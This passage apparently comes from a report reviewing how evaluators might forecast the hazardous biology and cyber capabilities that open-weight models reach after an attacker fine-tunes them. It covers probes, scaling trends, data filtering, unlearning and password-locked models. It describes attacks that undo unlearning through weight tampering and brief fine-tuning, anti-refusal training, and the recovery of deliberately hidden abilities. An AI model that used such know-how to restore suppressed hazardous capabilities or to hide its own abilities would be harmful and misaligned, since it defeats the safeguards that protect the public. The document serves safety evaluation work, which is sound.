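Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, looked for unexpressed knowledge in OLMo 2, a family of open models. Because the models' training text is public, they could count how often the subject of each question appeared in it. On four-choice questions about subjects that appeared only once, the seven-billion-parameter model got 53.6% right, while a linear probe scored 84.3. On questions about the most frequent subjects, the model got 86.5% right, while the probe's score was about the same as before, at 82.3.

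Ye and colleagues conclude that the model encodes rare facts that it fails to express. They warn against comparing the probe's score directly with the model's accuracy, because the probe's score measures how well the activations separate correct from incorrect, while accuracy counts right answers. They rely on rankings instead. Across 24 combinations of model, prompt and rarity, the rare-fact probe score ranked 9th and the rare-fact accuracy ranked 23rd. But a probe that judges correctness might do well by detecting when the model is guessing, even if the model doesn't encode the right answer.

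The model certainly contained some of the rare knowledge. Five solved examples in the prompt raised its accuracy on rare subjects to 63.3%, but on questions about events after its training text ended, they raised it only from 33.9% to 35.7%. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, answered 68.2% of the rare questions correctly without examples, and its probe score was the same as the smallest model's. Ye and colleagues did not fine-tune the models on these facts, so their results can't show whether a wide gap between probe score and answer accuracy predicts a large gain from fine-tuning.

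### Information that a linear probe misses

Suppose a compound is stable when it is acidic and cold or alkaline and warm, and unstable otherwise. A model's activations might represent acidity with one number and temperature with another. Together the two numbers determine whether the compound is stable, but no weighted sum of them separates the stable cases from the unstable ones. A linear probe trained on equal numbers of all four combinations would give every case a 50% probability of being stable, while a small neural network using the same two numbers could classify them all correctly.

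Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023), in *Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, express this limitation mathematically. Mutual information is the amount that one quantity reveals about another. If $Y$ is the correct answer and $h$ the activation, then

$$I(Y;h) \ \ge\ H(Y) - L_{\text{probe}},$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the answer before anyone looks at the activation and $L_{\text{probe}}$ is the probe's average loss. With four equally common answers, $H(Y)$ is 2 bits. If the probe's loss is 0.5 bits, the activation holds at least 1.5 bits about the answer. It may hold more, because a better classifier might have a lower loss.

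A linear probe can miss information that a layer's activations contain. Each layer computes its activations from those of the layer before, so it can't contain more information about the answer than the earlier layer did. Yet linear probes often score best on a middle layer. Choi and colleagues explain that the middle layers rearrange the information into a form that a weighted sum can use, although some of it may be lost in the process.

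The experiments used a speech model with 300 million parameters and recordings of words and individual speech sounds. Fine-tuning the layers above the one being studied always gave a higher estimate of the information in that layer than a linear probe did. According to the paper's theory, probing and fine-tuning estimate the same quantity, and fine-tuning usually estimates it better because it can change more of the network.

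Training a linear probe resembles a very restricted form of fine-tuning, in which an attacker may train only a single linear layer. The probe's held-out score is therefore roughly a lower bound on the fine-tuned score, at least for tasks that involve choosing from a fixed set of answers. An attacker with the weights could train the same probe, so a high score is a warning. A low score might only mean that the knowledge is in a form that a linear probe can't use.

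A larger, non-linear probe should miss less of what the model knows. Some researchers object that it may learn the task from its own training examples instead of detecting knowledge the model already has, though Choi and colleagues think a probe's size does not change what it is meant to measure. The objection matters less for forecasting, because an attacker with the same examples could teach the model the same thing. But the evaluator should still compare the probe with one trained on a model that lacks the relevant knowledge.

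### New facts built on old ones

The best evidence that a probe can forecast the effect of fine-tuning comes from Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*. They studied which known facts a model can build on when it learns something new. They call a fact active if the model can build on it in a given task, and inert if the model can recall it but not build on it.

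They started from relations that pretrained models already know, such as which continent a place is in, and replaced each answer with a randomly chosen animal. If Europe becomes crab and Asia becomes zebra, the new relation links Paris with crab and Tokyo with zebra. The training sentences presented this as a detail from an imaginary novel in which each place has an animal emblem, so the model was not learning anything false about the real world.

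Mehri and Schütze fine-tuned the model on some of the places without mentioning continents or the replacement rule, then asked it about the others. If Munich was left out, for example, and the model still links it with crab, the model must be using information it already had about Munich and Paris. They call the accuracy on the left-out items the relation's generalisation.

Before any fine-tuning, the researchers measured how easily a linear probe could read the original answers, such as Europe for Paris, from the model's activations. They reduced each activation to 16 numbers and used the same places that they would later use for fine-tuning. They scored the probe by cross-validation, splitting the places into ten groups, training on nine and testing on the tenth, and repeating this until every group had been tested. They then subtracted the accuracy of always choosing the most common answer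 from the probe's accuracy. With five equally common answers, for example, a probe with 80% accuracy would have a reading of 0.60. They also measured recall, the unmodified model's accuracy at completing sentences such as "Paris is located in".

The study covered 11 open-weight models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and 70 relations, such as a company's headquarters or a town's population band. The table gives the correlation with generalisation across the 70 relations, and each range runs from the model with the weakest correlation to the model with the strongest.

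| Measurement on the unmodified model | Correlation with generalisation |
|---|---|
| Probe reading | 0.87 to 0.92 |
| Probe reading, controlling for recall | 0.79 to 0.86 |
| Probe reading, controlling for all four factors | 0.70 to 0.82 |
| Recall | 0.63 to 0.74 |
| Recall, controlling for the probe reading | 0.40 to 0.58 |

The four factors are recall, the number of possible answers, the number of items used in fine-tuning, and how often those items appear in a large collection of pretraining text. Any of them might have made a relation both easy to probe and easy to extend. Controlling for them weakens the correlation but leaves most of it. The probe reading alone accounts for 76% to 85% of the variation in generalisation between relations (the squared correlation), and recall alone for about 40% to 55%.

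The result also holds when arbitrary choices change. Mehri and Schütze repeated the experiment on their smallest model with new random animals and a new training order, and the correlation stayed at 0.92 or 0.93. When they replaced the animals with words from 13 other categories, such as artefacts or substances, it stayed between 0.91 and 0.93. They also tested one nine-billion-parameter model before and after its developer's post-training, and the correlations were 0.87 and 0.90. A probe may therefore suit outside evaluators better than loss on held-out text, which requires a base model they may not have.

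The fine-tuned models' mistakes support the same conclusion. A model that links Munich with zebra has in effect put Munich in Asia. Mehri and Schütze translated 37,571 wrong answers back in this way and compared each with the answers that the probe ranked highest for the same item. The probe's top three answers included 21.5% of the errors, against 8.8% when the researchers shuffled each model's wrong answers among its items. The top three answers from recall included 11.5%, against 7.3% after shuffling. The probe does not explain most errors, but it gives some information about what fine-tuning builds on, even for single items.

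The forecast works partly because a probe learns only which items share an answer, regardless of the answer's name. If Mehri and Schütze had trained their probe with the labels crab and zebra instead of Europe and Asia, its score would have been the same. The score is therefore also the result of a very small training run on the new task itself, one that changes nothing inside the model. An evaluator can fit the probe to a hazardous task's own answers, so they may not need to work out which existing knowledge the task draws on.

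A probe trained to predict the answer itself only works if the same few answers recur across questions. In a four-choice test such as WMDP, the letter B stands for a different answer in each question. An evaluator could instead train a probe to judge whether a proposed answer is correct, but Mehri and Schütze did not test that kind of probe.

### Limits of the correlation

Mehri and Schütze calculated each correlation across relations within one model. Their results support predictions such as that a model will generalise more readily about continents than about company headquarters. A developer or a hosting platform usually wants to compare models, and a strong correlation within each model doesn't guarantee that probe readings are comparable between models. In an invented example, a probe reading of 0.5 might correspond to 70% generalisation in one model and 40% in another, even though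 the readings rank the relations almost perfectly in both. Someone who fitted a line to the first model and applied it to the second would overestimate generalisation by 30 points at that reading.

The facts were also harmless, covering subjects such as towns and companies. Developers neither train models to refuse questions about these subjects nor remove the answers from the pretraining text. Specialist laboratory knowledge may be rarer in that text than anything in the 70 relations, and it may depend on combinations of conditions, which a linear probe handles badly.

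The experiment measured generalisation after one fixed training procedure, whereas an attacker would try several and keep the best result. Every model in the study reached 100% on the items it trained on, whether the probe reading for the relation was high or low, so the reading does not help predict whether a model will memorise facts that an attacker already has. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's medical codes were facts of this kind. The probe is more relevant when an attacker has examples covering part of a subject and hopes the model will generalise to the rest.

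In the study, the model only had to choose one word from a short list, which does not resemble troubleshooting an experiment or using a command line.

### A genomic model trained without human-virus data

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) measures something closer to hazardous capability. It applies a framework called BioRiskEval to Evo 2, an open-weight model that processes DNA sequences much as a language model processes text. To reduce the risk of misuse, Evo 2's developers left out of pretraining the viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells, so the model initially did poorly on tasks involving them.

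The two relevant tests compare a model's predictions with laboratory measurements, one for the effects of mutations and the other for virulence, the severity of the disease a virus causes. The scores are correlations, so 0 means the predictions are no use and 1 would be a perfect match.

| Test | Source of the prediction | Unmodified model | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of mutations | The model's own output | 0.034 | 0.164 |
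| Effects of mutations | Linear probe | 0.159 | Almost unchanged |
| Virulence | Linear probe | 0.46 | About 5% higher |

Before fine-tuning, the model's output suggested that it had learned almost nothing about mutations in these viruses. But the probe's score was close to what the output reached after fine-tuning, and about the same as the score of a protein model whose developers had not filtered out these viruses. Wei and colleagues conclude that the activations already contained useful information despite the filtering.

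This is encouraging but weak evidence that probes can forecast the result of fine-tuning. It comes from one model on one test, and the fine-tuned score was still rising as training continued, so how close it came to the probe score depends partly on when the researchers stopped. The probe also learned from examples with known answers, while the scores in the first row came from the model's ordinary output. The probe and fine-tuned scores did not have to agree, and they might not on another model.

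As a control, Wei and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general language model not trained on DNA sequences. Evo 2's probe score was 52.8% higher on mutations and 77% higher on virulence, which puts Llama at about 0.10 and 0.26. So Llama reached roughly two thirds of Evo 2's probe score on mutations, and more than half on virulence, with no training in genomics. Without the control, an evaluator would have credited Evo 2's entire score to its pretraining.

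The virulence test also provides evidence about whether loss is a useful signal. Fine-tuning greatly reduced the model's perplexity on the relevant sequences but barely changed the probe score for virulence. Wei and colleagues suggest that perplexity may be a poor proxy for this kind of knowledge.

They stress that the correlations are modest and that the model's current abilities are not easy to exploit. A correlation of 0.16 accounts for less than 3% of the variation in the measured effects. The virulence data covered only one type of virus, and Evo 2 was the only filtered model they tested. Language models are a different problem because their hazardous tasks usually involve explaining and planning in words.

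### Estimating task success from internal states

An evaluator can also train a probe to predict whether the model will succeed at a task. Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, wanted to let developers check a model's abilities often during training, which is slow if the model has to write full answers each time. They had a seven-billion-parameter model answer thousands of questions several times each, and trained a probe to predict its success rate on a question from its activations while reading the question. The probe could then estimate the success rate on new questions before the model wrote anything.

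The results are AUROC scores, the chance that the probe gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen question that the model usually gets right than to one that it usually gets wrong. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. Averaged over six tests of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and coding, a linear probe scored 0.581, about the same as a prediction from the model's loss on the question. A small neural network that read the activations of every layer scored 0.789. This is direct evidence that a linear probe can miss much of the information in the activations, though it concerns whether the model will succeed rather than which facts it contains.

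The probe worked best on a set of coding exercises, at 0.916, and worst on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, at 0.674. MMLU is the closest of the six to the multiple-choice tests that evaluators use for hazardous knowledge, so results on those tests are likely to be nearer the bottom of the range.

The probe cut the time for a full set of tests from roughly an hour to about three minutes. For models that write out long reasoning, it was 232 times as fast. However, the developer must first run the ordinary tests to get the probe's training data, so the method suits someone who has many versions of the same model to check.

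Liu and colleagues trained a probe on an early checkpoint, and it still worked on much later checkpoints from the same run, with an AUROC of about 0.75 on the last. The probe takes each checkpoint's own activations as input, so it estimates how well that checkpoint performs now. It can't forecast the effect of fine-tuning before the fine-tuning is done.

The probe is also better at ranking questions than at estimating an overall score. Liu and colleagues added random noise to a model's weights, which reduced its actual average score from 49.8% to 29.2%. The probe, trained on the undamaged model, predicted a fall from 51.6% to 45.6%, less than a third of the actual drop. Adding noise is different from fine-tuning, but a probe that understated gains to the same degree would seriously understate the danger of a model that an attacker had improved.

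For a developer running a full fine-tuning test, such a probe could speed up scoring of successive versions, but it would not reduce the kind of training or expert work that went into OpenAI's test of gpt-oss. A hosting platform could benefit more, because other people have already fine-tuned the models it holds. A probe trained on one popular base model might help the platform choose which of its thousands of variants to test first. Liu and colleagues tested successive checkpoints rather than variants from different people, so the platform would have to check the probe's estimates against ordinary tests on a sample of its variants.

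## Whether trends across many models forecast the result

Forecasting from trends across many models might require no new measurements on the new model, unlike using loss, prompting or a probe. If models that do well on ordinary benchmarks also tend to do well on hazardous tasks, an evaluator could forecast a new model's scores on hazardous tasks from the general benchmark scores its developer has already published.

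*Safetywashing* (2024) tested models as their developers released them and found strong correlations between biology scores on the WMDP test and both general ability (0.875) and training compute (0.911), the number of calculations used to train a model. (The paper gives both figures a minus sign because it treats a low WMDP score as the good result.) An evaluator also needs to know whether such a trend still holds after an attacker has fine-tuned the models.

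### One curve for many models

To learn how a benchmark score grows with compute, developers usually train the same kind of model at three to five sizes and fit a curve. This is expensive, and the curve may not apply to another developer's models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) instead fits curves to models that other people had already released.

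The researchers started with 77 pretrained models from 21 families. A family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer trained in much the same way, such as Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They collected each model's scores on eight standard benchmarks covering subjects such as general knowledge, common sense, school mathematics and programming.

Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, so eight scores contain a lot of repetition. Principal component analysis replaces them with a few weighted sums, chosen to keep as much as possible of the variation between models:

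$$S_m = \Gamma B_m.$$

Here $B_m$ is the list of model $m$'s benchmark scores, each row of $\Gamma$ holds the weights for one component, and $S_m$ is the resulting short list of components. The first component was roughly a weighted average of all the benchmarks and accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. The second gave more weight to mathematics and coding, and the third mainly to programming. Together, the three accounted for about 97% of the variation.

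Ruan and colleagues then related the components to compute:

$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f,$$

where $C_m$ is the model's training compute, and $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ describe how efficiently family $f$ turns compute into ability. Within each family, a straight line accounted for more than 90% of the variation in the first component. The lines differed between families, so two models with the same compute could have quite different abilities.

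Finally, they fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, from the components to the score on a target task:

$$Y_m \approx h\,\sigma(\beta^{\top} S_m + \alpha), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

$Y_m$ is the score as a fraction, $\beta$ holds a weight for each component, $\alpha$ is a constant and $h$ is the highest score the curve allows, which was 1 in most of the fits. In an invented example, a model has components of 2.0, 0.5 and −0.3, the weights are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, and $\alpha$ is −1.2. The sum is $1.6 + 0.3 - 0.06 - 1.2 = 0.64$, which the sigmoid turns into a forecast of about 65% when $h$ is 1.

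The last formula doesn't include compute, so an evaluator can use it for closed models such as GPT-4, whose training compute is secret. Ruan and colleagues related abilities to compute mainly to put the abilities on a scale that is easy to understand. With that scale, they could state how much compute a Llama 2 model would have needed to match any other model.

### Forecasts for agents and for chain-of-thought

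They tested the method by fitting it to weaker models and predicting the scores of stronger ones. For agents, they used AgentBench and AgentBoard, whose tasks require many actions in a row. They held out the top 10% of models on each, which meant GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 on AgentBoard. The curves predicted these scores accurately, although the models used for fitting had scored more than 10% lower. Programming ability had a large weight on both tests.

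This is encouraging for hazardous command-line tasks, since it suggests that ordinary benchmarks can help predict performance on long, interactive work. But the evidence is three predictions about two models.

Ruan and colleagues ran a fuller test with chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. They fitted one curve to models' GSM8K scores with ordinary prompting and another to their scores with chain-of-thought. The gap between the curves shows how much the technique adds at each level of ability. They left GSM8K out of the benchmarks that produced the components, since including it would have made the prediction trivial. Curves fitted to 47 models, none trained with more compute than Llama 2 7B, predicted the scores of stronger models both with and without the technique. Curves based directly on compute or model size were less reliable.

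In May 2024 they also published some predictions for tasks on which weak models score close to chance. They checked these that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, and the predictions held up well.

Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the principal components mostly reflect model size. Across 4,395 models and 19 reasoning tasks, the first component accounted for over 73% of the variation. In a typical fit, model size alone accounted for about half of the differences in that component. Kearns's method, which treats size as a separate variable and allows for measurement error, predicted most of the left-out tasks better than principal components did.

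It may not matter that a component reflects model size if the only goal is accurate forecasts, but the link to size gives evaluators a simple baseline. The number of parameters in an open-weight model is public, so a forecast based on a dozen benchmarks is worth the extra work only if it is more accurate than one based on size.

### Replacing the prompt with a fine-tuning run

An evaluator could try the two-curve method on fine-tuning by fitting one curve to the scores of helpful-only versions and another to the scores of fine-tuned versions. The gap between the curves would be the expected gain from fine-tuning at each level of general ability. Ruan and colleagues leave fine-tuning to future work.

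The data would be much harder to get, because each point on a fine-tuning curve would take a full fine-tuning test rather than just the set of prompts needed for a point on the chain-of-thought curve. Ruan and colleagues found that 12 well-chosen models were enough to reproduce their chain-of-thought results. If each model needed the seven-figure computing budget that Wallace and colleagues gave their imagined attacker, 12 tests would cost at least $12 million in computing alone. A forecast for the next model would then cost very little, so the expense might make sense for a government institute or a group of developers.

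The data would also be noisier. Every model in the chain-of-thought test got the same eight worked examples, whereas a fine-tuned score is the best result a team can get from many training methods. If the team trained one model well and another badly, the gap in scores would look like a difference between the models themselves. An evaluator would also need a separate set of tests for each attacker budget.

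Fine-tuning may also improve some of a model's abilities while weakening others. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three underlying abilities: comprehension, reasoning and predicting the next token. Instruction-tuned models tended to be better at reasoning (correlation 0.44) and worse at predicting the next token (−0.50). The researchers advise some caution because their statistical model fitted poorly with so few language models.

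The nearest thing to a trend for fine-tuned scores comes from Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They used scores from thousands of models that developers and hobbyists had trained further after pretraining. For each level of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only 2% of these models exceed. They call this the capability boundary, and it also follows a sigmoid:

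$$q(z) = y_0 + L\,\sigma(a + bz),$$

where $z$ is the logarithm of the pretraining compute, $y_0$ is the floor, $L$ is the distance from the floor to the ceiling, and $a$ and $b$ set the position and steepness of the curve. With $10^{24}$ calculations, for example, the boundary was 42% on GPQA and 56% on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge.

On four of six benchmarks, including these two, the share of new models below a boundary fitted to the previous period's models stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. This result is weaker than it sounds, because even a boundary drawn far too high, with every model below it, would miss the target by only two points. But a second measure, which also counts how far scores lie from the boundary, was stable as well.

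Mathematics was much less predictable. In a related analysis, Zhang and colleagues estimated that the attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% at the start of their data to 94% at the end on hard mathematics problems, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Part of these increases probably came from better pretraining, but a forecast based on the early mathematics boundary would have missed nearly all of the later gain.

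Pretrained models were already close to the boundary on knowledge tests but far below it on mathematics and following instructions. This suggests that a trend could forecast results better on hazardous multiple-choice questions than on tasks that require long reasoning. But probably few of the people who trained these models were trying to teach them virology. The boundary also leaves out the top 2% of models by design, and those are the models that matter most to someone worried about misuse.

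A hosting platform could draw such a boundary for hazardous tasks by scoring the altered models it already holds. It would not have to test them all, since Zhang and colleagues recovered nearly the same boundaries with about 20% of the evaluation resources. The boundary would show what people have achieved so far, but it would miss anything a determined attacker kept private.

### From release dates to agent scores

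Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six methods of forecasting the scores of the best available models at a given time. Each method starts from either training compute or release date, and predicts a benchmark score either directly or through one of two measures of general ability. One is the first principal component. The other is the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. A model's rating depends on which opponents it beats.

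The method they went on to use has two steps:

$$z = c\,x + d, \qquad y = \sigma(e\,z + f).$$

The first is a straight line that predicts the Elo rating $z$ from the release date $x$, fitted only to models that were the best of their time. The second is a sigmoid that predicts the benchmark score $y$ from the rating, fitted to all the models. The constants $c$, $d$, $e$ and $f$ come from the fitting.

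Pimpale and colleagues backtested the methods by fitting them to the earlier models in a set of 38 and predicting the later models' scores on six benchmarks. The table shows the typical error for the best models, in percentage points.

| Starting point | Directly to the score | Through Elo | Through the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

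The best method used release date to predict the first component, then used that component to predict the result. Pimpale and colleagues instead chose Elo for their real forecasts because almost every leading model has a rating, while many lack some of the benchmark scores. They warn that the measured errors give little idea of accuracy a year ahead, because they come from very few models and test periods as short as two months.

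They then forecast results on three agent benchmarks: SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software bugs), Cybench (hacking exercises) and RE-Bench (machine-learning research). For the first two, they made a low-elicitation forecast by running 17 models with simple tools, a limit of 50 messages and little effort to improve the results. For a high-elicitation forecast, they added the best public results, which came from more elaborate software around the models.

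| Benchmark | Low-elicitation forecast for January 2026 | High-elicitation forecast for January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% |

For RE-Bench they made only one forecast, a score of 0.73, where 1 is the level of a human expert.

The 33-point gap on SWE-Bench Verified is more than three times the method's typical error in the backtest. It comes entirely from tools, prompts and repeated attempts, without any change to the weights. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, scored about 33% with the simple tools and 62.2% with the best public software. An attacker could use that software and also fine-tune the model. An evaluator who fits a trend to casually measured scores may therefore forecast such scores accurately and still greatly underestimate what an attacker can reach.

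Pimpale and colleagues think the gap on Cybench was smaller because people had put far less effort into that benchmark. If so, a small gap may mean only that few people have tried to close it. Most hazardous tasks are probably more like Cybench in this respect, because fewer people publish their attempts to improve scores on them.

Checking the low-elicitation forecasts requires repeating the test with the same simple tools and limits. The high-elicitation forecast for SWE-Bench Verified is easier to compare with published scores, but the benchmark is flawed. According to Epoch AI's page on it, *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed, just over a quarter of the set, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. Those problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that failed all of them and solved everything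 else would score about 84%, below the forecast of 87%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A score near the forecast would therefore be poor evidence that the trend had correctly predicted ability.

Pimpale and colleagues didn't account for models that use much more computing to reason before they answer, and they expected this to make their forecasts too low. Their longer-term forecasts were also very uncertain. They expected agents to match human experts on RE-Bench around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033.

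### gpt-oss and o4-mini

Wallace and colleagues' study of gpt-oss includes a small test of whether general ability predicts hazardous ability. OpenAI had filtered gpt-oss's pretraining data for harmful content, particularly dangerous biological knowledge, and had roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. It had not cut the biology data for its closed model o4-mini in this way. The two models scored similarly on GPQA and on AIME, a mathematics competition, so Wallace and colleagues expected o4-mini to do better at biology.

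To compare gpt-oss and o4-mini fairly, Wallace and colleagues gave both the same anti-refusal training. The two models performed about equally well on the biology tests. The researchers conclude that gpt-oss is "not off trend" and that reducing the biology data had little effect.

This result favours forecasting from general scores, because an evaluator who knew only the two models' GPQA and AIME results would have predicted their biology results correctly. But two models are very weak evidence of a trend, especially when both come from the same developer. GPQA also contains biology questions, so the models were already partly matched on biology.

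The cut in the data was also mild. A model trained on half as many biology papers has still been trained on a great many, and the facts in the missing ones often appear elsewhere. Removing nearly all the text on a dangerous subject might give a very different result.

The comparison also covers the models after refusal training but before the extensive biology training that gpt-oss went through. It shows that two models with similar general ability had similar helpful-only scores. It is unknown whether they would also have gained the same amount from domain training, because OpenAI did not report such training for o4-mini.

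### Too few independent models

To forecast fine-tuned scores from three components, an evaluator has to estimate a weight for each component and a constant, at least four numbers in all. The gpt-oss study provides known fine-tuned scores on hazardous tasks for one frontier model, which is not enough to estimate these numbers. More data exist for harmless tasks, including Yuan and colleagues' five LLaMA models and Zeng and colleagues' 50 variants, but each set comes from one developer or research team.

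Models from the same family share training data, methods and mistakes, so they aren't independent evidence. Thirty models from five families may contain little more information about a new developer's model than five models would. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) analysed the main component of variation in benchmark scores from 18 models made by eight organisations. Safety scores on AgentHarm, which tests whether AI agents carry out harmful requests, had a weight of +0.33 in that component. Leaving out Meta's models changed the weight to −0.10, while leaving out one model at a time changed its sign in only one of 18 cases.

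An evaluator should therefore test a trend by leaving out whole families. Ruan and colleagues' main test instead split the models by compute, so Llama 2 7B helped to fit the curves that predicted larger Llama 2 models. Their later check on newly released models is better evidence on this point, although the data also included older models from some of the same families. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise criticises an earlier approach for overlooking systematic differences between families.

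### Models beyond the trend

Developers most want a forecast for their newest and strongest model, which usually lies beyond the range of the data. Suppose every model so far has scored 20% or less on a hazardous task, and the new one is three units higher on the scale of general ability than the strongest of them. A sigmoid that passes through 20% at that earlier model gives a forecast of 60% if its slope is 0.6 per unit and 81% if its slope is 0.95. Low scores that vary by a few points from run to run can't reliably show which slope is right.

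The scale of general ability can also reach a ceiling. Pimpale and colleagues point out that the first component stops rising once models reach the top score on all the benchmarks used to compute it. Two strong models may then look equal even if one is much more capable. An evaluator can add harder benchmarks, but then has to run them on the older models too. Elo ratings don't have this ceiling, but a rating is meaningful only relative to the other models being rated at the time.

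A model with an unusual training history may depart from the trend in either direction. Ruan and colleagues found that Microsoft's Phi models, trained largely on synthetic text, started to benefit from chain-of-thought at a lower level of ability than other families, but their gains then grew more slowly. Models trained mainly on code showed a similar pattern. A model trained heavily on biology might likewise gain more from hazardous fine-tuning than its general scores suggest, so the trend would give too low a forecast. Including a few harmless biology benchmarks among the inputs should catch some of these cases.

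When a developer has deliberately removed hazardous knowledge from a model, the trend may instead overestimate the released model's score. The removal would barely change general benchmark scores, so the trend would forecast the score of an ordinary model of the same ability. That forecast might still be about right if an attacker could restore the knowledge.

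## Models whose hazardous knowledge was filtered out, unlearned or hidden

How easily an attacker can restore a model's hazardous knowledge depends on why the model seems to lack it.

Suppose three models each score 27% on a four-choice test of hazardous biology, where guessing would score about 25%. The filtered model was not trained on the relevant material, because its developer removed it from the pretraining data. The unlearned model was trained on the material and then trained further in an attempt to suppress that knowledge. The locked model has the knowledge but was trained to give poor answers unless the prompt contains a password. Fine-tuning has to teach the filtered model the material, but it mostly has to elicit knowledge that the unlearned and locked models already have. A good low-compute signal would distinguish the three models.

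### Filtered models

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models, some on ordinary data and some on data without hazardous biology. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents by dropping every one that contained at least two terms from a list of those typical of the subject. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

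O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of biology text related to the hazardous topics, and the filtered models remained resistant to relearning the hazardous knowledge throughout. They also compared these models with ones protected by circuit breaking, which retrains a finished model so that hazardous material disrupts its internal activations. They report that filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as safeguards added after pretraining.

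This attack was small in absolute terms, taking about 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues think good training text would be harder to get than computing power, since collecting it could take tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expertise. The models were also weak, because the team stopped pretraining once the unfiltered one got half the WMDP biology questions right. A more capable model might learn more from the same text.

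Filtering does not always work this well. OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss's training data had little effect on the model's biology scores, and Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of the filter matter a lot. They conclude from the research so far that filtering gives durable protection when it removes a whole scientific field, but not when it removes a niche topic or a tendency such as toxicity.

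A filtered model can also use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one. The circuit-broken models often failed even with the abstract in the prompt, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with the abstracts. Anyone making a forecast for a filtered model therefore has to state whether the attacker's version will have a browser. O'Brien and colleagues argue that an attacker who can search for the information could read it without the model's help. This argument is good for single facts but weaker for a task that combines many sources.

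### Unlearned models

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model. They saved eight versions of the model during training with each method and added one public model, for 65 in all. They tried to recover the hazardous biology knowledge with five attacks that only changed the prompt and six that tampered with the model's weights or activations.

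The table gives WMDP biology scores for the original model and for the best version from five of the methods. The last column shows results from a test of long written answers.

| Model | Score before attack (%) | After the best prompt attack (%) | After the best tampering (%) | Written answers (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 |
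| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 |
| GradDiff | 25 | 27 | 67 | 1.3 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 |

The best versions from the other three methods reached 64% or 65% after tampering. Fine-tuning for 16 steps or fewer restored more than 30 percentage points for every method that had left the model otherwise usable. For six of the eight methods, a single step restored more than 25 points. TAR resisted tampering best, but its models could barely write coherent text.

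Scores before tampering did not predict scores afterwards. Of the eight methods, ELM had the lowest score before any attack and the highest after tampering, matching the original model. Prompt attacks predicted little better. They raised the score for representation rerouting by only 2 points, while tampering raised it by 40. An evaluator would have come much closer by ignoring the unlearning and assuming that the model knew as much biology as its general ability suggested. For O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, the same assumption would have given far too high a forecast.

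Che and colleagues also tested whether a model's resistance to one kind of attack predicts its resistance to another. Three underlying factors explained 89% of the variation in how well the attacks worked, so resistance to different attacks is substantially related. Mild tampering, such as deleting some of the weights or fine-tuning on harmless text, tended to work on the same models as the prompt attacks. The two attacks that fine-tuned on biology behaved differently from the other attacks and from each other.

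This is a problem for forecasting, because fine-tuning on the hazardous subject is the attack that evaluators most want to predict. Che and colleagues mainly studied the reverse, using tampering to estimate how well a model would resist prompts nobody had tried yet. For that purpose, fine-tuning gave a cautious estimate. The better of the two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models, and on 60 when the UK's AI Security Institute supplied private prompt attacks. All 65 models came from the same original, so other models might behave differently.

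### Locked models

Natural examples of hidden abilities are rare, so researchers create them by locking some of a model's abilities behind a password. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt and colleagues tried to recover the locked abilities without the password.

On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, fine-tuning on one good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, possibly because each one gives the model only a letter to learn from. Fine-tuning on good answers to one kind of problem often restored the ability on other kinds too, even those that Greenblatt and colleagues had locked with a different password.

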